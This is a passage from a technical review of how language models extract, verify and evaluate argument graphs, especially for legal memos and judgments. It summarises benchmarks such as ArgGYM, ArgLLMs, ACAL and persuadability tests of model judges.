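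The system also started from essays in which people had already marked the claims, premises and links, so the test skipped most of the work of argument mining. CAF-Gen had to preserve that structure and add premise types, proof standards and argument schemes. The accepted graphs kept 99.1 percent of the original links, but only 67.1 percent of their links matched the annotators'. Bąba and Chudziak interpret the other third as connections that were implicit in the essays. That may be true of many, but links the system invented would also lower the percentage that matched.

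### Testing the reviewer on graphs known to be correct

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, later tested a reviewer of this kind against known answers. They converted human-annotated graphs of 112 short, non-legal texts to a Carneades-style format, then made 404 copies with one defect each. Gemini 3.7 Flash, prompted with the role of CAF-Gen's Reviewer, examined every graph three times.

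| Injected defect | Graphs | Found in at least one run | Found in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required field removed | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two items with the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to an item that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Circular support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The reviewer was less reliable on the 112 correct graphs. It objected to 11 of them, and it changed its verdict between identical requests on 6.2 percent of the 112. A loop like CAF-Gen's would send about one correct graph in ten back for an unnecessary revision, which could introduce an error.

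An exact validator, an ordinary program that tests for each defect, found all 404 with no false positives. This was certain in advance, because the validator's rules define the defects and it had already accepted the 112 originals. The result does show that this job doesn't require a language model. The validator was also faster, taking about a millisecond per graph while the model took nearly three seconds.

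Some of the model's objections came from reading an exception as support, although the prompt explained how exceptions work. In the contract example, this would mean treating the fact that a party is a minor as a reason to think there is a contract. The model objected to 8 of 58 correct graphs with exceptions (13.8 percent) and 3 of 54 without (5.6 percent). With so few objections, the difference could be due to chance.

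In a further test, the same model generated graphs. It always used permitted values where the format listed them, but the format let it write the name of the argument scheme freely. In 27 of 385 arguments, it entered something that isn't a scheme, such as "undercutter_argument". A checker that looked up critical questions by scheme would find none for such an argument. Listing the permitted schemes in the format would let the validator catch these labels.

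### Which check should come first?

Bąba and Chudziak conclude that cheap, exact checks should come before expensive, fallible ones. They propose this order:

1. An exact validator examines every graph. It checks for missing fields, broken links and cycles, and confirms that the words of every statement occur in the source text.
2. A solver translates each valid graph into ASPIC+ and computes the grounded extension. It blocks graphs that it can't evaluate and flags those whose main claim is defeated or undecided.
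3. A language model judges what no exact tool can decide, such as whether the graph matches the meaning of the text.
4. Several models debate the point, but only where the system is uncertain. Earlier work by the same researchers found that debate over confident answers added doubt without improving accuracy.
5. A person decides whatever is still unresolved.

They have not built the solver stage, so what they say it would catch is a prediction. They also have not measured whether the whole sequence produces better graphs than a model reviewer alone.

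The solver's flag would also be ambiguous for a legal memo. If the main claim comes out defeated, the extractor may have produced a wrong graph from a sound memo, in which case the graph must be redone. Or the graph may be correct and the memo may undermine its own conclusion, which is the fault the reader wanted to find. The reader can tell which only by comparing the graph with the text.

### How accurately models extract arguments from judgments

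Legal text is harder to turn into an argument graph, and predicting the graph's links is the least developed step. In *Argumentation Structure Prediction in CJEU Decisions on Fiscal State Aid*, Santin, Grundler and colleagues (2023) note that predicting links could help identify fallacies and inconsistencies, but that few datasets exist and the reasoning is complex.

The most complete recent test is Banihashemi's July 2026 master's thesis, *A Multi-Agent LLM Pipeline for Argument Mining on Legal Judgments*. It used ten judgments from Demosthenes, a corpus of 40 EU Court of Justice decisions on fiscal state aid. Grundler, Santin and colleagues introduced the corpus in *Detecting Arguments in CJEU Decisions on Fiscal State Aid*. Five agents worked in sequence, each passing its results to the next.

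The table gives the scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the better of two models, with worked examples in the prompt. F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of right answers that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Task | F1 when each agent gets correct input | F1 in the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Find the argumentative sentences | 0.89 | 0.89 |
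| Identify premises | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Identify conclusions | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Sort premises into factual and legal | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Name the argument scheme (average of six) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Find support links | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Find attack links | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Gemini was good at recognising which sentences belonged to an argument but poor at identifying the links between them. Errors by earlier agents explain little of the poor linking, because the link scores hardly improved when the agent received the annotators' own premises and conclusions. The weak score for conclusions is also a problem, because a checker needs the correct conclusion to test whether the argument proves it.

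The scoring was strict. If the annotators linked one sentence to a second and the second to a third, it counted a direct link from the first to the third as an error, even though many readers would accept it. Some of the labels are also doubtful, because the experts who annotated the corpus agreed almost perfectly on arguments from rules but no better than chance on arguments from classification.

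The attack score is based on only 21 links, compared with 559 support links. Attack links are rare partly because the annotators marked only the court's findings, not the parties' submissions, so a brief or memo might contain many more. Because of this imbalance, an extractor could label every link in these judgments as support and be right 96 percent of the time, but a solver using its graph would never find a claim defeated.

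Studies of other courts mostly cover the easier tasks. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) reports scores of 82.6 percent for detecting argumentative paragraphs in decisions of the Czech Republic's highest courts and 77.5 percent for classifying the types of argument. The first score is the average of the F1 scores for paragraphs without arguments (96.0 percent) and paragraphs with arguments (69.3 percent). The model missed 37 percent of the paragraphs that contained an argument.

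*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) tested four open models on three tasks using Italian legal documents. On two of the tasks, identifying the parts of an argument and naming its scheme, only one model scored above 0.50. In *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*, Held and Habernal found that Flan-T5 and Llama 3, whether fine-tuned or prompted, did not beat a much smaller RoBERTa model at identifying detailed argument types.

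Those language models are old, and models stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro have also come out since the thesis. Newer models may extract links much better, but a lawyer should see their scores on legal text before relying on an unchecked graph.

### One misread link

In the dealer's case, argument A is that the signature binds the buyer, B is the infancy defence, and C is ratification. B attacks A, and C attacks B. Dung's frameworks record only attacks, so if an extractor mislabels a single attack as support, that attack disappears from the graph.

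| Links misread as support | Attacks that remain | Grounded extension | Does the contract bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B on A, C on B | A, C | Yes |
| C to B | B on A | B, C | No |
| B to A | C on B | A, C | Yes |
| Both | None | A, B, C | Yes |

In the second row, the extractor labels the buyer's promise as further support for the infancy defence, perhaps because both sentences concern the buyer's age. The infancy defence then has no attacker, so the dealer loses the case even though the memo's argument was correct.

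The last two rows give the right answer from a wrong graph. With both links misread, the program accepts both A and B, although they have opposite conclusions about whether the contract binds. A consistency test would catch that contradiction but not the error in the third row, where the program accepts the same arguments as it would with the correct graph. That error would matter only if the ratification argument later failed, because the program would still treat the buyer as bound. Testing an extractor by its final verdicts would therefore miss some of its mistakes.

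The validator accepts all four graphs because each has its fields filled in and its links connected. A person can quickly check the labels in a small graph, but has to reread the memo to find an attack that the extractor never recorded.

### Repairs that hide the fault

An extractor can also make a graph that is better than the text. CAF-Gen did this in two of the essays that Bąba and Chudziak examined by hand. In one, the annotators had linked no support to the claim that dormitories and apartments both have benefits, and CAF-Gen linked two other statements to it as reasons. In the other, CAF-Gen merged "saving some part of your earnings is essential" with a claim that there was no choice but to save for some time.

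Bąba and Chudziak count both changes as improvements, which they may be for a collection of student essays. But in a legal memo, the first change would hide an unsupported claim. The second could hide a conflation of two legal doctrines, or create one if the system treated "the contract is void" and "the contract is voidable" as the same claim.

Adding unstated premises carries a similar risk. Suppose a memo argues that the buyer ratified the contract by acknowledging that they made it. An extractor filling in the missing premise will add "acknowledging a contract ratifies it". That premise is wrong under the North Carolina instruction, but the graph is now well formed and a solver will accept the conclusion.

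The validator's comparison with the source text would catch this premise, because its words don't occur in the memo. But if applied strictly, the check would reject every implicit premise, including the harmless ones. It would also miss the added links in the dormitory essay, because the statements they connect were in the text.

Carneades handles added premises better, because the extractor can enter each one as an assumption and the reviewer can mark it as questioned. A questioned assumption holds only if someone supports it, so the argument about acknowledgment fails until the memo's author cites some authority. For added links, a program could evaluate the graph with and without them and report whether the conclusion changes.

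Circular reasoning needs separate treatment because Carneades doesn't allow cycles. The proposed validator blocks any graph that contains a cycle and sends its location to the generator for repair. This was right in the experiment, because Bąba and Chudziak had inserted every cycle themselves. But a memo's own reasoning may be circular, such as the claim that the contract binds because the buyer ratified it, and that the buyer must have ratified it because the contract binds. An accurate graph of that memo contains a cycle, and removing it would hide the fault. The reader should therefore see the validator's report on the first graph before any model repairs it.

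## Whether language models can compute argument status themselves

Given a correct argument graph, a program can compute exactly which arguments survive. If language models could do this as reliably, a lawyer could ask one whether a memo's conclusion withstands the objections to it, without needing a separate program. Researchers have tested this ability with problems that state every argument and attack, so the models don't have to extract them from legal text.

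### Witnesses who accuse one another of lying

For their 2025 benchmark, Steging and colleagues generated attack graphs and turned them into puzzles about witnesses. The rule is to believe witnesses unless someone testifies that they are lying. In one puzzle, the question is whether to believe that the train is late.

| Witness | Testimony | Accusers | Believe the witness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | The train is late | Bob, Charlie | No |
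| Bob | Alice is lying | None | Yes |
| Charlie | Alice is lying | Dan | No |
| Dan | Charlie is lying | None | Yes |

Nobody accuses Bob or Dan, so F(∅) = {Bob, Dan}. Dan's testimony defeats Charlie's accusation, but no testimony defeats Bob's. Applying F again therefore adds nothing, and the correct answer is no.

GPT-4o concluded that the train was late. It mentioned Bob's accusation, a defeater given in the prompt, but then reasoned from Alice through Charlie to Dan and left the accusation out of its final step.

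The benchmark has two main sets of puzzles. In the first, 1 to 25 witnesses form a single chain, each accusing the one before. In the second, several chains branch off from the first witness, with up to 15 witnesses in all. The first witness is credible only if every branch has an even number of witnesses, which is true of about 9 percent of these puzzles. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

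| Model | Correct: single chains | Correct: branching, first witness credible | Correct: branching, first witness not credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 94.7% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.6% | 80.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3% | 72.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.4% | 56.4% | 76.3% |

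Four of the six models were much better at accepting a credible claim than at rejecting a defeated one. A program that always answered no would get 91 percent of the branching puzzles right, more than any of these models.

The mistaken acceptances are still mistakes if the rule is read literally. On that reading, any accusation, even a liar's, is enough to discredit a witness, so some of the official "yes" answers are wrong, but every official "no" is still right.

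Longer chains were generally harder. GPT-4o almost always solved chains of two witnesses but did poorly on every longer chain with an even number of witnesses. More branches could make a puzzle easier. Among puzzles with 15 witnesses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst with two branches and was nearly perfect with many, probably because a puzzle with many branches usually has one that consists of a single accuser whom nobody answers.

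Steging and colleagues also shuffled the order of the testimony. GPT-4o's accuracy on claims it should reject then rose from 48 to about 75 percent, while its accuracy on claims it should accept fell from 95 to 76 percent. They suggest that GPT-4o tends to assume the first argument it reads is correct. Legal memos often begin with their conclusion, so a model with this tendency would be biased towards accepting it.

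OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved all 75 chains it received. It then attempted 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed and made 22 mistakes, each time accepting a witness's claim it should have rejected. These models are about two years old, and Steging and colleagues expected newer ones to do better.

### Teaching a model the algorithm

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, gave models numbered arguments and a list of attacks between them instead of stories. The 2,000 test graphs had 6 to 25 arguments each. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the whole grounded extension, and GPT-4o was correct on 54 percent of the graphs.

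Training two small models on 60,000 worked examples raised accuracy from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 18 to 95 percent for Llama 3 8B. Each example includes a reason for every step. For instance, argument 6 is accepted because it has no attackers, argument 2 is rejected because 6 attacks it, and argument 1 is accepted because 2 was its only attacker.

On graphs with 26 to 35 arguments, larger than any in the training set, the two models scored 85 and 80 percent. Versions trained without the worked steps scored 68 and 58 percent. Training on the worked steps evidently helped, but accuracy still fell as the graphs grew. Typical errors included inventing an attack, misstating the status already computed for an argument, and stopping before the calculation was complete.

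The models were trained on answers from an algorithm that is always right, and even the best of them was less accurate than that algorithm. Training would be more useful if the skill carried over to disputes in ordinary language. Li and colleagues did not test this, and they list mapping real situations onto graphs as a problem for later work.

### Twelve tasks in ASPIC+

The most detailed test so far is *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026). Its 1,440 generated problems are in ASPIC+, so the models had to work with premises, strict and defeasible rules, and rankings as well as attacks. Six of the twelve tasks involve analysing or formalising a set of rules. In the other six, the model changes the rules to produce a required result, for example by constructing a counterargument.

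The PyArg engine computed or checked the answers. A second engine, Arg2P, ran 11,400 evaluations of the problems and their variants and matched PyArg on the status of every claim. An error in the answer key is therefore unlikely to explain the models' scores.

The table gives the share of problems that each of four models, out of 18, solved completely at its best setting. The levels run from 1 to 15, and higher levels have richer structures.

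| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a description into formal rules | 99.2% | 97.5% | 67.5% | 14.2% |
| Recover the support for an accepted claim | 85.8% | 58.3% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| Diagnose why a claim fails | 57.5% | 60.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Give the status of several claims | 61.7% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Decide acceptance under a stated semantics | 98.3% | 76.7% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
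| Predict what an update changes | 86.7% | 64.2% | 46.7% | 5.0% |
| All twelve tasks | 82.4% | 62.9% | 45.0% | 29.0% |
| All tasks, levels 1–5 | 88.1% | 76.7% | 57.5% | 45.2% |
| All tasks, levels 11–15 | 76.5% | 49.6% | 35.0% | 16.0% |

Deveci and colleagues did not test Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so the scores do not directly measure several of the strongest current systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 32.5 percent for claim status also looks odd. On partial credit, the model scored 61.4, below the much weaker GPT-OSS-120B at 78.1, which suggests that many of its answers were missing or unreadable.

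The results also varied with how the problem ranked arguments. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9 percent of the problems that ranked arguments by their last rules, the principle Sartor adopts for law, and 71.8 percent of those that ranked them by their weakest elements. The two groups contained different problems, so the ranking method may not explain the whole gap.

### Diagnosing why a claim fails

The diagnosis task is closest to what a lawyer needs from a check. The model receives a set of rules and a claim that the engine does not accept. It must give the claim's status and every point where support for the claim fails. For each point, it must name the part under attack, the defeater and the kind of attack. If something attacks the defeater without success, the model must also name the rule that saves the defeater.

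The car dealer's case can show what a full answer looks like. If the buyer promised to go ahead without knowing that the law imposed no duty to pay, the diagnosis of the claim that the contract binds would be:

- Status: overruled.
- Point of failure: the conclusion that the contract binds.
- Defeater: the infancy rule.
- Kind of attack: rebuttal.
- Why the defeater survives: the rule about promises made in ignorance defeats the claim of ratification.

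The benchmark's problems have the same form but use codes instead of facts. In one published example, the claim `im1` is overruled, and its support fails in three places.

| Part under attack | Defeater | Kind of attack | What saves the defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise `fl4` | Premise `-fl4` | Undermining | Nothing required |
| Rule `so1` | Rule `ze6` | Undercutting | Rule `si5` |
| Conclusion `cs7` | Rule `vo7` | Rebutting | Rule `pu0` |

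An answer counts as a complete success only if every entry is right. A separate score gives partial credit. When a problem requires survival explanations, as this one does, the formula is

score = 0.60D + 0.15S + 0.25V

where D is the F1 score for the points of failure, S is 1 if the status is right and 0 otherwise, and V is the F1 score for the survival explanations. Suppose a model gets everything right except that it omits `pu0`. It has one of the two explanations, so V is 0.67 and the score is 0.92, but the answer still counts as a failure.

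Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.94 on this scale but completed only 57.5 percent of the diagnoses, so its typical failure was probably small. Even a small omission can matter, because without the last line of the dealer's diagnosis, a reader might think the buyer's promise had rescued the contract.

Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 57.5 percent of the diagnoses at low, medium and high reasoning effort, though its overall score rose from 61.5 to 82.4 percent with more effort. It may have misread some convention of the task in the same way each time, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

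### Training on the engine's verdicts

Because an engine can check any answer, its results can also serve as rewards in training. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, this way on new problems from levels 1 to 12. The share of 1,440 separate test problems that it solved completely rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent. On levels 13 to 15, which were not included in the training, the share rose from 6.2 to 38.4 percent.

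Most of the gain came from the six construction tasks, in which the model changes the rules. Success on these rose from 24.4 to 80.0 percent, but on the six analysis tasks it rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 percent. A lawyer checking a memo mostly needs analysis. Most of the construction tasks also let the model add rules of its own, which a lawyer could not do without inventing law. In one problem, for example, the reference solution defeats a claim by adding a rule that leads directly from an existing premise to the opposite conclusion.

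The improvement carried over only partly to tests in ordinary language. Scores rose by one or two points on three tests of reasoning with exceptions or new information, and did not measurably improve on two others. On one of these two, Belief-R, the model almost never withdrew a conclusion when new evidence required it, before or after training. These results come from one training run on one small model, so the improvement might carry over more in a larger model.

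### Leaving the conflict to an engine

Deveci and colleagues describe LLM-ASPIC+, a system by Fang, Li and colleagues in which a language model works out how the rules apply to the facts and draws the individual inferences. An ASPIC+ component then decides which of the conflicting conclusions stand.

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) tests a similar division of labour. The model writes a program in answer set programming, a logic language suited to defaults and exceptions, and a solver runs it. If the program fails, the model uses the solver's feedback to revise it. The average relative improvement over the models alone was 52 percent; a rise from 50 to 76 percent correct, for example, would be an improvement of that size. Most of the gain came from the revisions.

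*ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) represents a model's explanation of its own answer as a Dung framework and uses an engine to compute which of its arguments survive. When new evidence undermines the explanation, the system finds a minimal set of edits that gives the arguments the desired status. Someone has to specify that status, and a user who specified that the original conclusion should stand would get a repaired defence of it rather than a test of whether it holds.

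Running an engine also takes little compute once a graph exists, because the time to compute the grounded extension grows only moderately with the size of the graph. As with the contract solver, the user should run the engine separately instead of relying on the model's report of the result.

### From formal puzzles to legal text

A high score on these problems can overstate a model's skill with real documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly formalised 97.5 percent of the ArgGYM descriptions, which a program had built from sentence templates that spell out each rule and ranking. The same model scored far lower in Banihashemi's test, which involved finding the links between arguments in EU court judgments. The two tests are scored differently, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. A court doesn't label its rules as strict or defeasible, and it may answer an objection several pages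 after raising it.

A low score can also understate how well a model would handle a real memo. Few memos contain 15 arguments that all bear on one conclusion, and the dealer's case has three. Words such as "minor" and "ratified" also give a model more information than labels such as `fl4` and `so1`, and it may have learned from training how infancy and ratification interact. That may be why some leading models in the Aethis tests handled the real naturalisation rules better than the invented spacecraft law.

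Familiar content can also lead a model to depart from the rules it has been given. In a puzzle with just two witnesses, GPT-4o mini did not accept Bob's accusation because no other evidence supported it. The puzzle's rule did not require corroboration, though a judge might sensibly ask for it. The same habit would cause errors where a statute or presumption departs from common sense. Models also gave different answers to puzzles with the same graph but different names and statements. Some of that variation may be chance, because Steging and colleagues did not repeat identical prompts.

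Comparisons between benchmarks give no clear rule for predicting one skill from another. Across 12 model settings, rankings on ArgGYM correlated strongly (0.82) with rankings on δ-NLI, which tests whether models can tell if new information strengthens or weakens an everyday inference. The correlation with DEFREASING, which tests how general properties carry over to particular cases, was −0.38. Neither test uses legal text, so a lawyer choosing a model would learn more from trying it on a few old memos with known flaws.

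## Argument graphs that decide the answer and let a person contest it

In several recent systems, a language model writes a graph of arguments for and against a claim and assigns each argument a numerical strength. A fixed formula then computes the verdict. A person who disagrees can change the graph and run the formula again. Because the model produces the graph itself, these systems avoid the errors of extracting one from finished prose.

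### How the formula works

Researchers call such a graph a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. It is bipolar because it records support as well as attack, and quantitative because every argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1. The usual formula is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate.

DF-QuAD starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their starting strengths. It then works towards the claim. If an argument has several attackers with strengths v₁ to vₙ, their combined strength is

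F = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

or 0 if there are none. The formula combines supporters in the same way. Let v₀ be an argument's starting strength, a the combined strength of its attackers and s that of its supporters. Its final strength is

v₀ − v₀(a − s) if a is at least s

v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a) if s is greater than a

Suppose the claim is that the car dealer's contract binds the buyer. The claim starts at a neutral strength of 0.5. The buyer's signature supports it with strength 0.4, and the infancy defence attacks it with strength 0.6. Its final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the verdict is that the contract does not bind the buyer. The table shows how a reader could change the verdict.

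| Change to the graph | Combined attack | Combined support | Final strength of the claim | Does the contract bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | No |
| Lower the infancy defence to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Add ratification, at 0.7, as an attack on the infancy defence | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Add a second supporter at 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.52 | Yes |

Only the third row is a good legal reply. In the second, the reader has just marked down an inconvenient argument. In the fourth, the new supporter might be that the buyer drove the car home, which doesn't answer the infancy defence. In Dung's frameworks, extra reasons can't save a claim from an unanswered attack, but under DF-QuAD weak reasons add up. DF-QuAD's approach suits questions on which courts weigh many considerations, such as undue hardship, but it is a poor model of a defence that settles the case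 once someone proves it.

### ArgLLMs

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach, called ArgLLMs. A model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of those arguments. The same model then scores the arguments, and DF-QuAD uses the scores to compute whether the claim counts as true.

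They tested it on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets covered common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medicine, but not law. They compared it with asking the model directly, asking for its confidence as a number, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. The table gives accuracy for the OpenAI models, with one argument on each side.

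| Model and claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | Confidence alone | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

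Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs give an explanation that a user can contest and perform about as well as chain-of-thought prompting, but the performance is comparable only in the last column, where the claim starts with the model's own confidence in it. That confidence alone was nearly as accurate, so the arguments added at most two points. When the verdict depended only on the arguments, accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower than when the model was asked directly. Most of the accuracy in the last column therefore comes from the model's confidence, which no argument in the graph explains.

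A user can contest an ArgLLM's answer by rescoring, adding or removing arguments. In one example, an attacking argument with a strength of 0.9 contained a fallacy. Lowering its strength to 0.5 changed the verdict from false to the correct answer, true.

Freedman and colleagues also proved that when a user strengthens or adds an argument on the claim's side, the claim's final strength can't fall, and that doing the same for the other side can't raise it. But a change may have no effect. For example, if one attacker already has a strength of 1, the combined attack stays at 1 however the user rescores the others. The proof doesn't cover whether a change is justified, so a user who is wrong about the law can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

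### ACAL's legal test

*Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning* (Cao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct legal test. Its system, ACAL, has ten legal roles, including prosecutor, public defender and paralegal. A model picks a team to argue each side, and each member writes two to five arguments using retrieved legal material. A model then scores the arguments.

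If opposing arguments have scores within 0.2 of each other, a model decides which is stronger, and the system raises or lowers their scores by up to 0.15. Cao and colleagues call this clash resolution. They also replace DF-QuAD with a formula called quadratic energy, which reacts less to small differences. On the contract example, quadratic energy gives 0.48, while DF-QuAD gives 0.40. If the claim's final score is between 0.49 and 0.51, the system disregards the graph and another model makes a binding decision.

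They used two tasks from LegalBench: deciding whether a statement is hearsay, and deciding whether a person's account of a problem belongs in the category "courts". The table gives accuracy.

| Method | Hearsay: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Hearsay: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Courts: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Courts: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 69.2% | 75.5% | 57.8% | 65.1% |
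| Chain of thought | 69.2% | 77.2% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Retrieval of legal texts | 71.3% | 75.5% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| Debate among three models | 74.5% | 77.6% | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| ACAL | 74.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 75.5% |

ACAL did about as well as an ordinary debate. Its small lead on the courts task with Flash-Lite is doubtful, because Cao and colleagues tested five sizes of score adjustment on that same task and used the best one. With any of the other four, ACAL would have scored slightly below retrieval. Newer models do better without a graph, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on the hearsay task in the Aethis tests.

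Without clash resolution or the final judge, ACAL with Flash-Lite scored 64.9 percent on hearsay, below the prompt with examples. Adding clash resolution raised the score to 72.8 percent, and then adding the judge raised it to 74.5 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model compare the arguments directly, rather than from the formula.

ACAL's main attraction for a lawyer is how much a user can contest. The interface lets the user object that a fact is wrong or missing, the wrong legal rule was applied, a precedent was misread or has been overruled, an exception or defence is missing, or the procedure was unfair. The user can then reject, edit or add arguments and suggest changes to their strengths or links. The system recomputes the verdict and logs who changed what.

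This menu works much like a list of critical questions. A lawyer who selects "missing exception" has a reason to look for the infancy defence even if no agent has mentioned it. But the dealer's lawyer and the buyer's lawyer could each edit the same graph until it gave the answer they wanted. The log would only record their edits, so someone would still have to decide which ones to accept.

### Correcting a rule for every case

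In ArgLLMs, a correction affects only one answer, so the model may repeat the mistake in the next case. Dejl, Williams and Toni's 2026 paper, *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, presents ArgEval, a system that carries corrections over to later cases. A model reads policy documents and builds one general graph for each possible decision. Every argument has a condition, such as the patient being at least 65. For a new case, a model extracts the facts, a program removes the arguments whose conditions the facts don't meet, and DF-QuAD scores the remaining arguments.

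Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on a medical task. It used four clinical guidelines to build graphs for nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The researchers then compared its scores with 3,240 labels for 360 invented patients. The labels came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed.

| Method | Matching labels: gpt-oss-20b | Matching labels: Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
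| Model gives a score directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ArgLLMs adapted to the task, best of 4 versions | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ArgEval, best of 8 versions | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| ArgEval, worst of 8 versions | 44.3% | 62.8% |

The wide range among ArgEval's versions shows the risk of general graphs, since a flaw in a graph affects every patient the graph applies to. A correction also affects all of those patients. Starting from one version, Dejl and colleagues examined a single patient, an 85-year-old with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. They adjusted the strengths of the arguments about one kind of radiotherapy and clarified two definitions that affect whether surgery is possible. After these changes, the share of matching labels for all 360 patients rose from 80.1 to 87.8 percent.

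That is an impressive gain from examining one patient, but the scoring was lenient. "Recommended" matches any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5, so a score of exactly 0.5 seems to match every label. For the patient they examined, the radiotherapy correction only lowered the score from 0.51 to just below 0.5, which turned an error into a match. The ranking of treatments across all patients also improved slightly.

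A legal version might have a general graph for whether a contract binds, in which infancy is an attacking argument whenever a party is under eighteen. A lawyer who noticed that the graph lacked ratification could add it once and correct the analysis of every later contract. This would be useful to an agency or a firm that handles many similar cases, but, as with an encoded statute, one lawyer's mistake would affect everyone's cases.

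### Who checks the starting strengths?

All three systems get their starting strengths from a language model, and none of the studies compared those strengths with experts' ratings. Freedman and colleagues argue that people would disagree too much for such a comparison to be ideal, and that the accuracy of the final verdicts is a better test. Verdict accuracy is a reasonable test for factual claims with known answers, but it is less helpful for a contested legal question, which may have no agreed verdict to check against.

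Other evidence gives little reason to trust the numbers. *ArgBench* (2026) tested three open models on rating the quality of arguments as low, average or high. The best macro F1 score, averaged over the three ratings, was 0.40, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. The models tended to choose the middle rating. If a scorer does the same in an argument graph, the two sides come out nearly equal and trivial differences decide the verdict. Cao and colleagues added clash resolution because they saw such ties in their own system.

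ACAL's scoring rubric reserves the top scores for precise arguments with authoritative citations and flawless logic. The rubric may make scores more consistent, but the model still has to judge whether the logic is flawless. An answer that cites a real appeal rule to support the wrong deadline could appear to deserve a high score.

A reader can find out which argument strengths affect the verdict. In the contract example, the first verdict changes only if the strength of the infancy defence drops below 0.4. Once ratification is in the graph, the contract is binding as long as ratification scores above about 0.33. A program could report such thresholds for every argument, so the reader could ignore numbers that make no difference. It is much easier to decide whether ratification is at least a moderately good argument than whether it deserves 0.6 or 0.7.

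### How advocacy sways a model acting as judge

If good writing affects how strong an argument looks to a model, it could affect the starting strengths too. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how advocacy influences models that decide cases. They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. Another 20 models or model settings acted as judges. Each model judge saw the facts and one argument per side, and the two arguments always came from different advocates.

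Every advocate argued both sides of every case. If only the merits mattered, each should therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability for a pair of advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is 0.25.

All 20 judges were persuadable. The more successful advocate in each pair won 58 to 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge, and 63 to 91 percent of the time in the most unequal pair. The table shows six of the judges, with win rates calculated from the published scores. The last column comes from a further test in which the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments.

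| Judge | Stronger advocate wins: average pair | Stronger advocate wins: most unequal pair | Decision changes when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the order test) | 61% | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 85% | 27% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% |

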